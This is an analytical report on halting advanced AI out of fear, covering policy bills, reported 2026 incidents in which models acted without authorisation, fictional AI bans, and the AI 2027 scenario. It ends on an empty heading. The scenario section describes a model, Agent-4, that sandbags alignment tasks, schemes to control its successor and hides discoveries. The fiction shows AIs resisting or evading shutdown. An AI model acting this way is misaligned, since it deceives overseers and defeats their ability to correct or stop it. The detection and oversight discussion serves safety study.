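# Halting Advanced AI out of Fear: Fiction, Policy Scenarios and the Record of Collective Responses

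## What it means to stop AI out of fear

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable AI models after one of them exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training on October 1, after an eleven-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had repaired its defences and cut the models off from the internet during training. OpenAI justified this restriction partly by "the current state of alignment research", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

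Stopping AI out of fear means no longer building advanced AI because people are afraid of what it may do, before anyone has shown how to build it safely. An industry, a country or a group of countries could do this. Two questions matter throughout. How well does collective fear track real danger? And what does stopping achieve if the safety problem is still unsolved when development resumes? The fear may be well founded, and one cannot assume at the outset that such halts are either mistaken or wise.

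People use the words for stopping AI loosely, so this report defines them. A *halt* is any stop to the development or deployment of AI. A *pause* is a halt intended to be temporary. A *moratorium* is a halt that authorities order or agree on until a given date, until a condition is met or until a further decision. A *ban* is a halt with no planned end. A halt is *fear-driven* if perceived danger causes it and, when it begins, no one has shown how dangerous or safe the systems are. *Demonstrated safety* means evidence that outsiders can check, showing that a system will behave acceptably or that people can keep it under control.

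OpenAI's restart did not meet that last standard because it relied mainly on the company's own tests. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI systems, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

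Slowing down differs from halting, though the border is blurry. OpenAI and Anthropic now prefer the word "pacing", which covers staggered releases and pauses in some training. Neither company is stopping, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### What people are afraid of

*Alignment* means that an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. The word also refers to research toward that goal. In a 2023 interview with Florence Read of the online magazine UnHerd, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the problem as how to make sure that an arbitrarily powerful AI system does what its builders intend. He treated the choice of goals as a separate question. He said that even pointing a system reliably at any chosen goal is hard, that the method has to keep working once the system is smarter than the people checking it,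 and that its builders might have to get this right on the first try.

*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and concede that there is no agreed one. The choice of definition determines what a ban would cover. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American legislators Sanders and Casar summarise a bill they announced in September 2026. Their definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Their ban would therefore include a system that only equalled human performance, which falls well short of superintelligence as Roussel and colleagues define it.

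An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Once AI systems can do most AI research, they can help design successors that do it better and so design the next generation sooner. Each round might not come faster than the last, though, because research also needs chips and experiments that take time. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and that people might lose control of the process, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. An *aborted intelligence explosion* is one that people stop after it has begun or when it is about to begin.

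The possibility of an intelligence explosion makes waiting for proof riskier. If progress is slow, people could expect a *warning shot* and have time to respond. A warning shot is an incident that causes limited harm and that people take as a sign that much greater harm is possible. If progress is fast, there might be little time between the warning and the greater harm. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

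### What starts a halt and what ends it

"Stop, because it is dangerous" gives a reason to start a halt, while "stop until it is safe" also says when to end it. An argument, an incident, a panic or a measured result can start a halt. It can end when safety is demonstrated, a deadline passes or the fear fades, and some halts have no end in view. A halt's *exit condition* is the stated test that must be met before it is lifted.

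What started a halt is a poor guide to how it will end. Over the summer of 2026, several AI developers admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites these incidents as grounds for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. OpenAI's own halt, after a similar incident, ended once the company had tightened its security.

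Halts that begin with an argument vary just as much. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) quotes a 2023 call by more than a thousand industry leaders and scientists for AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months". Six months could pass without any progress in alignment research. The bill itself, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop construction until Congress enacts legislation that safeguards the public from the dangers of AI. A vote would end that moratorium, regardless of what researchers had learned by then.

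### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a halt with stated conditions for ending it is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and only with "strong public buy-in".

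Observers have disagreed about what sort of halt this is. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) uses "ban", while the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* uses "moratorium". The organisers' press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, who says it is neither a ban nor a moratorium "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. By this report's definitions, it is a call for a moratorium because it has an exit condition, though that condition might never be met.

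Public buy-in is a separate condition from safety, and the prohibition would be lifted only if both were met. It would therefore stay in place if the public did not want a system, even a perfectly safe one, and public enthusiasm alone could not lift it. The case for requiring buy-in rests on consent, since everyone would bear some of the risk from superintelligence whether they wanted to or not, as Bostrom remarked to Read. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who signed, wants the public to have a much stronger say.

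Scientific consensus is closer to demonstrated safety, but it too is a fact about what people believe, and experts can agree and be wrong. The Statement also doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus existed or how much risk would be acceptable. One signatory, thezvi, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he wants the risk of everyone dying to be "very low", which he distinguishes from zero, but another signatory could insist on a much stricter limit.

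### Four outcomes

Suppose, simplifying, that the danger is either real or not, and that people either halt or do not.

| | People halt | People do not halt |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | They avoid the harm, or put it off | A *miss*: the harm comes |
| **The danger is not real** | A *false alarm*: they lose the benefits for nothing | They get the benefits, and the fear proves empty |

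People who halt seldom find out which row of this table they were in, because no catastrophe follows whether the halt prevented one or the alarm was false. Critics can cite that outcome as proof that the fear was silly, and supporters can cite it as proof that the halt worked. Going ahead is only somewhat more informative. A disaster would show that the danger was real, but a dangerous technology can avoid disaster by luck for a while and look just like a safe one.

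The table also hides how much a correct halt achieves. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss if it is real and nobody stops, *D* the cost of halting, and *e* the share of the loss that the halt really averts. Halting is then worth its cost when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *D*.

If the loss would be a hundred times the cost of halting, and the halt averts all of it, halting is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 1 per cent. If the halt averts only a tenth of the loss, the probability has to exceed 10 per cent. Much of the disagreement about halts is about *e*, the share of the loss that a halt would avert. *e* is smaller if some parties cheat, which is why advocates care about *verification*, the means by which parties to a halt check that the others are keeping to it. It is also smaller if there is an *overhang*, a build-up of chips, algorithms or knowledge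 during the halt that permits a sudden jump when it ends. And if nobody makes progress on alignment during the halt, it may only postpone the loss.

This argument doesn't require proof that the danger is real, just as people buy fire insurance without proof that their house will burn. But the inequality is easy to abuse, because a large enough *L* will justify stopping almost anything, and nobody has measured *L* or *D* for superintelligence. Halting AI might also mean losing enormous benefits, if it would have cured diseases or prevented other disasters.

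### Fear and evidence

A halt based on fear can also be based on evidence, because fear is partly a judgement about danger and evidence can feed it. The U.K. AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 cases in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI did things they had no permission to do during cyber tests, such as trying to set up fake identities online. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the technology executive Dan Shipper says that researchers inside the AI companies had become worried because the problem looked more widespread than they first thought. His account is second-hand, but if he is right, the people with the best view of the evidence grew more afraid as they saw more of it.

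Incomplete evidence can also justify caution. When OpenAI tested a model called Astra in August 2026, it said it could not "rule out" that the model had reached the company's Critical level of cyber capability, and it tightened its controls. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls* reproduces the wording. OpenAI had not shown that Astra was that dangerous, but it had measured a result too worrying to ignore.

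Fear also does not always lead to a call to stop. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not call for a halt. Perceptions do seem to drive the decision, whether or not they are accurate. In Roussel and colleagues' account, states choose between racing and pausing according to the perceived, rather than actual, harm of losing control of AI.

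### Who has to prove what

When nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official of the U.S. National Security Council who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, puts it on developers. He says in Hardin's release that until they and their funders know that such a technology cannot escape human control, "it must not be unleashed". There are good reasons for this view, since developers hold most of the information and stand to profit, and a loss of control over superintelligence might be impossible to reverse.

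The opposing view is that whoever wants to stop a useful technology should have to show that it is dangerous. A halt also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug that AI helped discover, and rivals may continue anyway. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues cite as a critic, warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that he believed AI could be built safely and that his company would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes both remarks. Under this approach, development continues by default, and the developer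 decides when it should stop.

I think the central problem for both camps is measurement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue in the same article that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose in future. If they are right, whichever side has the burden of proof will lose, because neither can meet it. Requiring proof of safety would then amount to a ban of unknown length, while requiring proof of danger would allow development to continue until something goes badly wrong.

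A company can place the burden of proof differently at different scales. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, under procedures OpenAI adopted in August 2026, staff who receive a safety alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must otherwise pause the training run or evaluation at once. Such a pause disrupts little, because the company can restart the run the next day. Applying the same rule to a whole industry would be far more disruptive, which explains some of the reluctance to adopt it, but the harm it guards against would also be far greater.

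### Could there be too much fear?

Bostrom had spent years warning about AI, but in 2023 he told Read that concern about it might now "overshoot". He thought that because people tend to follow one another, worry could escalate quickly. AI could become so stigmatised that nobody dared say anything good about it, which might lead to a permanent ban, a "permafrost" in which advanced AI never arrives. He said this seemed "unlikely, but less unlikely than it did a year ago".

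Bostrom thought this would be a tragedy because he believed every path to a really great future runs through superintelligence. He also argued that the order in which technologies arrive matters. If advanced synthetic biology comes first, then molecular nanotechnology, then AI, humanity has to survive three separate dangers. If AI comes first and goes well, it could handle the other two. He admitted that this argument was too simple, since people also need time to prepare for AI, and he returned to the question of timing in a formal model in 2026.

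The obvious reply is that a society can reverse excessive caution but not the loss of control over a superintelligence. Bostrom answered that a civilisation which waits a thousand years is unlikely to stay on track for that long. Whether a halt would become permanent is a separate question about politics and institutions, and in his interview he expresses a worry about it more than he offers evidence.

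He said the right level of concern was slightly greater than the level at the time, and he wanted society to reach it "and stop there". That judgement was about 2023, before the break-outs and the bills of 2026, so it does not show whether concern has since passed that level.

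## Novels, films and games in which thinking machines are banned

Samuel Butler imagined a permanent ban on machines in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about 150 years before Bostrom worried about one. A traveller reaches a remote country whose people live much as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century. When they find a watch on him, a magistrate takes him to a museum full of broken steam engines and old clocks, and relents only when the traveller offers to leave his watch there. The traveller at first takes the look on the magistrate's face for fear, then realises it is hatred.

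Some five hundred years earlier, a written argument had persuaded the country to destroy its machines. Butler gives it at length as "The Book of the Machines", which grew out of a newspaper article he had published in New Zealand in 1863. In that article, quoted in The Marginalian (2022), he asked what creature would succeed humans in "the supremacy of the earth". The Book's fictional author argues that the dullness of present machines proves little about future ones, because anyone who had seen the Earth as a lifeless ball of cooling rock would have declared consciousness impossible there, and yet it came. He adds that machines have changed far more in a few centuries than animals or plants have.

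He then answers objections. Machines cannot reproduce by themselves, but he points out that red clover also needs the bumblebee, and says people do for machines what the bee does for clover. Machines have no will, but he argues that an engine driver obeys his masters because they give him food and warmth, much as they give the engine coal. Even if machines are only servants, he says, people now depend on them so heavily that humanity would die out in six weeks without any tools or mechanical knowledge.

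The author admits that none of this shows that any machine is dangerous. He fears the speed of change, and wants people to check it "while we can still check it" by destroying advanced machines that he concedes are harmless. He accepts that a sudden end to steam power would bring anarchy. Some of his countrymen would rather accept the rule of the machines. They expect machines to treat people as kindly as people treat their domestic animals, and they think the change will take ten thousand years or more and be too gradual for anyone to notice. If they are right, no single event will warn people that it is happening. He replies that the idea of anything surpassing his race horrifies him, and he expects the whole country to feel the same horror.

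Only one writer made a serious reply, and the public decided that he had lost the argument. He said that machines are detachable limbs, with a spade lengthening the forearm and an umbrella serving as an organ for keeping dry. The danger he saw was that machines might make life so easy that the human body would wither.

The winner had asked for the destruction of every invention of the previous three hundred years. The parties settled on 271 years after several years of wrangling over a mangle, a machine that washerwomen used for pressing laundry. They ruled it dangerous and set the limit just far enough back to include it. A cut-off by date is easy to apply because no inspector has to judge whether a device might one day think, but it also bans harmless inventions.

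Civil war followed and reportedly halved the population. The anti-machinists fought with the best weapons they had and invented new ones during the war. After they won, they burned the engineering books and the workshops. The halt therefore did as much harm as many of the disasters that halts are supposed to prevent.

Three centuries later, when people were no longer angry, antiquarians collected the fragments and worked out what each machine had been for, but they had no wish to use any of them. Custom now upheld the ban, so it survived even though people understood the machines again. The country treats illness as a crime, and owning a watch is considered almost as bad as having typhus. The ban is still in force when the traveller escapes.

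In the preface to his second edition, Butler called the argument an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". The losing reply was closer to his own thinking, and in 1901 he traced a biological theory that he believed to be "quite sound" back to it. People who cite Butler as a prophet of machine takeover seldom mention that he considered the argument specious, though its conclusion could still be true.

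### The Butlerian Jihad

The best-known ban in science fiction takes its name from Butler's novel, as Plough's *Maniacal Visions* points out. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), a war called the Butlerian Jihad destroyed the thinking machines more than ten thousand years before the story begins and left behind a commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Herbert describes the war only in asides, an appendix and a glossary entry, according to which it lasted 93 years. *Dune notes*, an online collection, reproduces many of these passages with commentary.

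Herbert attributes the revolt to the way people used thinking machines. A Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, an order of women trained in politics, tells the young hero that humans once handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but that this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". In a later novel the emperor Leto II, who carries his ancestors' memories, says that the revolt's target was "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". The rebels had already lived under the arrangement they overthrew, whereas the Erewhonians acted on a forecast.

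In *Dune*, people obey the ban mostly out of religious belief and disgust. Even a fencing machine used for sparring has a "taint of old immorality" about it. The commandment's boundary is less clear than *Erewhon*'s 271-year cutoff for inventions. The Reverend Mother thinks the commandment should have forbidden machines that *counterfeit* a human mind, and engineers on the planet Ix build machines that come close to violating it and sometimes do.

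Specially trained people replace the computers. Mentats do the calculation and analysis, the Spacing Guild specialises in mathematics and runs interstellar travel, and the Bene Gesserit practise politics. The Reverend Mother says proudly that the revolt "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop, an image Benjamín Labatut takes up in Harper's (2024). But the resulting empire is feudal, and a few noble houses and closed schools hold the power. The Jihad removed the machines people had used to dominate one another, but left them free to do so by other means. The substitutes also have human failings. One ruler, Alia, trusts her mentat so little that she longs for an obedient machine.

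In the *Dune* novels, the ban on thinking machines is never lifted, but the danger remains, and after millennia of prohibition nobody has learned how to make such a machine safe. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), a character has a vision of self-guided machines hunting down the last humans in their burrows. The emperor, Leto, responds to the danger by scattering humanity so widely that no single threat can reach everyone.

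### The same commandment for different reasons

Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson retold the war in a series of prequels, beginning with *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002). According to Hachette's summary (*The Butlerian Jihad*, 2012), ambitious tyrants first used computers to seize the heart of an old empire. Their computers, each called Omnius, then took power from them and ruled brutally for a thousand years. In this version the war is a slave revolt against machines. Song reports another origin, in which a machine judged a woman's unborn child unfit to live and ended her pregnancy without her knowledge, and the public outrage led to the war.

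All three versions end in the same ban, but they imply different conditions for lifting it. If the machines themselves are the danger, showing that they are safe would be a good reason to lift the ban. If the danger is the people who own machines, a perfectly obedient AI makes matters worse, so progress on alignment is no reason to lift it. The story of the pregnancy supports a much narrower rule, that machines should not make such decisions about people.

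*Dune notes* makes a good case that Frank Herbert did not have a robot uprising in mind. A preacher whom Leto remembers from the Jihad tells his congregation that humans must set their own guidelines, which would be an odd emphasis if machines were slaughtering them. Alia, who also has ancestral memories, thinks of a machine as something "you could never distrust". Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* also argues that people in the books feared those who designed and controlled the machines more than the machines themselves. But the evidence is only a handful of sentences of backstory. Brian Herbert and Anderson say they had Frank Herbert's notes, though some fans doubt how much those notes contained.

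### A ban that rests on a staged attack

In the television series *Star Trek: Picard* (2020), the Federation, a union of planets that includes Earth, bans synthetic people after an attack by android workers at a shipyard on Mars in 2385. The androids disable the planet's defences and destroy the yard, killing 92,143 people and wrecking a fleet that was to evacuate the Romulans, a rival people whose sun is about to explode. The Federation knows who carried out the attack but, like almost everyone else, does not know why.

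Researchers may still run simulations and publish, but may not build an android. The leading scientist in the field disappears and continues working in secret on a distant planet. Holograms that can talk, reason and help to run a starship remain legal, so the ban covers things that resemble the attackers but not others with similar abilities.

A secret Romulan order, the Zhat Vash, had tampered with the androids to bring about this ban. Its members had found an ancient message and taken it as a warning that advanced synthetic life leads to the destruction of everyone else. The message was actually meant for synthetic beings, as an offer of help against their oppressors. The androids on the hidden planet begin to summon those helpers when a Romulan fleet comes to wipe them out. The effort to prevent the catastrophe therefore nearly causes it, but the androids stop in time. The Federation lifts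 the ban after the plot comes to light, although no one has shown that androids are safe.

The ban was based on a false alarm about Mars. The wider fear is harder to dismiss, because the androids could have summoned something that would have killed billions of people. The Zhat Vash misunderstood the message but were roughly right about the danger, and they did more than anyone else to bring it closer.

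### Five shorter cases

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), AI is legal but may not make itself smarter. An international police force named after the computing pioneer Alan Turing registers AI systems and destroys any that begins to do so. The rule is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, though Gibson doesn't explain what prompted it. An AI called Wintermute evades the rule by recruiting criminals to break its restraints, and it kills the Turing agents who arrest one of them. Wintermute then merges with a second AI, and daily life goes on much as before.

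In the *Mass Effect* games (from 2007), the galaxy's governing Council outlaws AI, a ban the games justify with the history of the geth. The geth were labouring machines built by a people called the quarians. When the geth began to ask whether they had souls, the frightened quarians tried to shut them down, but the geth fought back and drove the quarians off their home planet. The Council still permits "virtual intelligences", programs that can hold a conversation but are not aware of anything. At the end of the third game, the player can destroy synthetic life, take control of the most dangerous machines or merge synthetic life with organic life.

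In Orson Scott Card's *Xenocide* (1991), the target is a single AI, Jane, who lives in the network that carries instant messages between planets. The authorities don't know she exists until she cuts off communications with a fleet that has orders to destroy a world. The interstellar government then plans for every planet to shut down the network at the same moment. The shutdown takes place in the sequel, *Children of the Mind* (1996), and Jane survives by moving into living bodies.

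Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, has written about an imaginary civilisation called dath ilan in several works of online fiction. Experts there foresee the danger, so their civilisation holds back computing and conceals its own history to keep anyone from stumbling on the idea. Meanwhile, a secret project works on alignment. The public never learns the reason, so it does not panic. Of all these bans, dath ilan's comes closest to having an exit condition, since it is meant to buy time for research. It also depends on experts who are competent, honest and obeyed, which Yudkowsky can ensure because he is writing fiction.

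The film *Transcendence* (2014) shows an aborted intelligence explosion. Colleagues upload the mind of Will Caster, a dying scientist. The uploaded Caster rapidly improves himself, builds a huge laboratory in the desert and heals sick people, whom he can then control. The government and anti-technology militants destroy him with a computer virus, which also brings down the internet and the power supply around the world. His intentions seem good only in retrospect. His opponents could hardly have known them, because a hostile superintelligence would also have had reason to begin by curing people.

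| Work | What triggers the halt | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Butler's *Erewhon* | A written argument about the future of machines | Still in force after 500 years |
| Herbert's *Dune* novels | People with machines dominate other people | Still in force, with a new machine threat in prospect |
| The *Dune* prequels | Machines enslave people | People defeat the machines and keep the ban |
| *Star Trek: Picard* | An attack staged by a secret order | The Federation lifts it when the plot comes out |
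| *Neuromancer* | Not explained | An AI escapes it |
| *Mass Effect* | A failed shutdown that became a war | The player decides |
| *Xenocide* and its sequel | Discovery of an AI in the network | The shutdown happens and the AI survives |
| Dath ilan | A forecast by experts | In force while they work on alignment |
| *Transcendence* | An uploaded mind grows very fast | The shutdown works and modern technology collapses |

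### What a plot can show

Counting the rows of this table can't establish whether bans usually last or whether AI systems usually escape them. Yudkowsky explained why in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. Writers choose events because they make a good story, so an event in a novel is no evidence of how often such things would really happen. He was more worried about people who know this and would never cite a film as proof, but who still take it as their starting point and adjust too little. By the same reasoning, his own dath ilan is no evidence that experts could manage a halt.

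The selection also favors bans that fail or leave a strange world behind, because writers need them for their plots. A moratorium that everyone obeys, and that authorities lift after twelve uneventful years because the research has succeeded, would make a poor film. According to Popular Science, the Jihad let Herbert avoid dealing with AI in the far future and write about power and society. He does not seem to have feared a machine takeover himself. In a non-fiction book about computers, quoted in *Dune notes*, he said the idea of computer intelligence defeating humanity made good drama "but it ain't gonna happen". The stories are also not independent of one another, since writers borrow from their predecessors.

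Fiction can show a mechanism, because an author has to fill in steps that a slogan leaves out. Butler had to decide which machines would be banned, and his characters end up arguing over a laundry machine. Herbert had to decide who would do the calculations without computers. In *Picard*, *Mass Effect* and *Xenocide*, a system that can defend itself learns that people intend to destroy it and acts to stop them. If AI systems came to value their own survival, a halt that began late might provoke the conflict it was supposed to prevent. These three stories assume that AI systems would value their survival, which only experiments on real systems could test.

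Other assumptions are easier to miss. Herbert's commandment holds across thousands of worlds for more than ten thousand years, with few rivals secretly building computers to gain an advantage, because his setting depends on it. Characters in *Transcendence* can stop an intelligence explosion with one virus. The plots need these outcomes, so they are not evidence that a real ban could last or that somebody could always shut an AI down. AI 2027 and AI 2040 are also narratives, but they are forecasts or proposals, so readers can fairly ask for a defense of each step.

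### Dune as an argument

On June 30, 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel published an essay titled *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI*. He proposed treating AI research like the creation of human-animal hybrids, which most people think nobody should attempt whatever the benefits. He made a moral case, writing that strong AI, roughly AI with a general, humanlike mind, is "immoral in and of itself". He thought predictions could not settle the matter, because the argument for an AI utopia was as good as the one for a dystopia. A taboo does not depend on an estimate of the danger, and he took from *Dune* a name for one and a picture of a society that keeps it.

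One of Hoel's readers objected that the people in *Dune* banned thinking machines only after a long war, and suspected that real people would also wait until they were fairly sure of the danger. Another reader, Geoffrey Miller, was more hopeful. In a comment on Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, he suggested the kind of wait Bostrom distrusted, a pause "just for a few centuries", since the benefits of AI would still be there afterwards.

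Hoel wanted companies to show that a new AI could not pass certain general tests and was "absolutely not conscious in the way humans are". In *A Proposal to ban AI research as “A Sound of Thunder”*, the science fiction writer Jetse de Vries (2021) replied that nobody knows how to test for consciousness, and that the only way to find out whether a system can pass a forbidden test is to build it and let it try. If it passes, what the ban was meant to prevent already exists. He concluded that only a ban on all AI research would be certain to work, but that such a ban had practically no chance of being adopted and countries such as North Korea would continue their research anyway.

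De Vries's point about testing is strong, and it applies to any halt that depends on measuring what a system can do. His argument from benefits is weaker. He estimated that self-driving cars would save at least 135,000 lives a year by preventing a tenth of the world's road deaths, but Hoel's rule would have allowed specialised systems, which might well include driving software. In Ray Bradbury's "A Sound of Thunder", a time traveller crushes a butterfly and returns to a changed present. De Vries compared stopping AI research to killing the butterfly, but Hoel could have used the same story to argue that creating a new kind of mind is the careless step.

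In Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, James Poulos objects to the slogan itself. He notes that some people concerned about AI already talk of airstrikes on data centres, and he fears what people will permit themselves once they believe they are in a holy war for survival. He points to five centuries of such wars in the West and would prefer that people freely choose to switch machines off. He also stresses that humanity had to burn the Earth with nuclear weapons to win the Jihad. That detail comes from the war against Omnius in the prequels, and a reader who knew only Herbert's account would have less reason to associate the Jihad with nuclear weapons.

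In *A Butlerian Hauntology* (2025), Syed Mustafa Ali asks whether the Butlerian Jihad could help to motivate an Islamicate response to AI. Liam Mullally, in his essay *The Prospect of Butlerian Jihad* (summarised on Roughly Daily), uses it to describe a broad public unease about AI, surveillance and the people who own technology companies. He thinks this unease has not yet become a coherent politics. He credits the new Luddites with drawing attention to exploitation, but he thinks that rejecting technology wholesale assumes a pure human nature that machines can corrupt. He traces that idea back to Butler's 1863 article.

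## Policy scenarios and exercises in which AI development is stopped

Forecasters and defence analysts also write stories about stopping AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over AI research. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. A committee slows the company down in one ending and lets it carry on in the other, based on the same evidence.

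"AI 2027" was meant as a forecast. Its contributors included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They were much less sure of events after 2026, because trends are hard to extend once AI speeds up AI research.

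### Warning signs without proof

By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they make a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week, and the company's staff can barely follow the work. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind.

Agent-4 is misaligned, but OpenBrain does not know this. The company trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a narrow area where answers were easy to check, training could not distinguish honest answers from ones that merely looked honest. Agent-4 therefore ends up wanting to do impressive research and treating the company's rules as an annoyance. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

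The company's safety team notices that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been putting some of its ability into doing those tasks badly. Probes that read its internal activity indicate that it thinks about deception and AI takeover even when its work gives it no reason to. The team has also built disloyal models as an experiment, and its methods would have neither detected the disloyalty nor cured it.

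Each result has an innocent explanation. Noise sometimes has strange effects, the probes give false alarms, and Agent-4 has to think about deception when it does alignment research. The experiment with disloyal models shows only that OpenBrain would miss the problem if it existed. But the results fit together uncomfortably well, and the safety team asks OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they don't want to lose the lead to China over circumstantial evidence.

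It may be optimistic to expect even this much evidence. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that it is very plausible nobody would catch such scheming at all, since Agent-4 is already better than people at AI research.

### The leak

In October, a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, which reports the warning signs, Agent-4's alarming knowledge of biological weapons and its ability to do most white-collar jobs. OpenBrain was already unpopular in July, when 25 per cent of Americans approved of the company and 60 per cent disapproved. Now Congress issues subpoenas, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

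In this story, people are angry about several things at once. Some legislators want to stop AI because of misalignment and others because of jobs, although unemployment is still within its historic range. China and Russia have used propaganda bots for years to turn Americans against the technology, and these help spread the alarm. The public is right about the danger, but largely by luck, since most of this would have happened even if the safety team had been wrong about Agent-4. The threat to jobs, AI's knowledge of weapons and the propaganda would have remained.

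The White House is frightened too, though according to a footnote nobody there admits it, because everyone agrees that they mustn't panic. Officials worry about both OpenBrain's AI and the company's growing power. They set up an Oversight Committee of government representatives and company leaders.

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project now depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of an AI takeover. Their opponents say the evidence is inconclusive and slowing down would sacrifice America's lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise in which Agent-4 would get some extra safety training and better monitoring, and the company would proceed at almost full speed.

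This compromise is tempting because it lets the committee respond to the fear without giving up much. If the researchers are right, it is also the most dangerous option, because extra training could teach Agent-4 to hide the warning signs. The committee would then feel safer even though the risk remained.

### What the slowdown finds

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, because of public pressure and its members' own fears. OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory through which half a million copies had been exchanging thoughts directly. The copies then have to write to one another in English, which weaker models can read. The safety team uses the lies it finds in these messages to train a better lie detector. OpenBrain had ignored its earlier detectors because they raised too many false alarms.

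The company also brings in several dozen outside experts, increasing its alignment expertise about fivefold. They take copies of Agent-4 saved in earlier weeks, isolate them from one another and question each about its past research. All the copies say the work is too complicated for people to understand. But when the experts press for details, the copies can't coordinate and begin to contradict one another. Agent-4 turns out to have largely figured out how to understand the inside of an AI system and to have hidden the discovery so that it could use it to control Agent-5. OpenBrain finally shuts Agent-4 down.

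The committee acts out of fear and gets its proof afterwards. Waiting for proof before the vote would have failed, because the team could get it only by isolating Agent-4 and questioning it. This is a good argument for short, limited halts on weak evidence. The argument is strongest when the halt lets people run a test they couldn't otherwise run, and when they know what they would do with the result.

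Despite its abilities, Agent-4 might fail to prevent its shutdown because it is brilliant at AI research but much worse at office politics, or because the committee acts before it learns of the decision. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, has since published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it and the plot departs from the earlier story over Agent-4's shutdown. A reader's comment on the new scenario identifies Agent-4's resistance as one of its two main assumptions. If resistance is likely, a committee would do better to act while its systems are still too weak to resist, but it would probably have even less evidence then.

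### From Safer-1 to superintelligence

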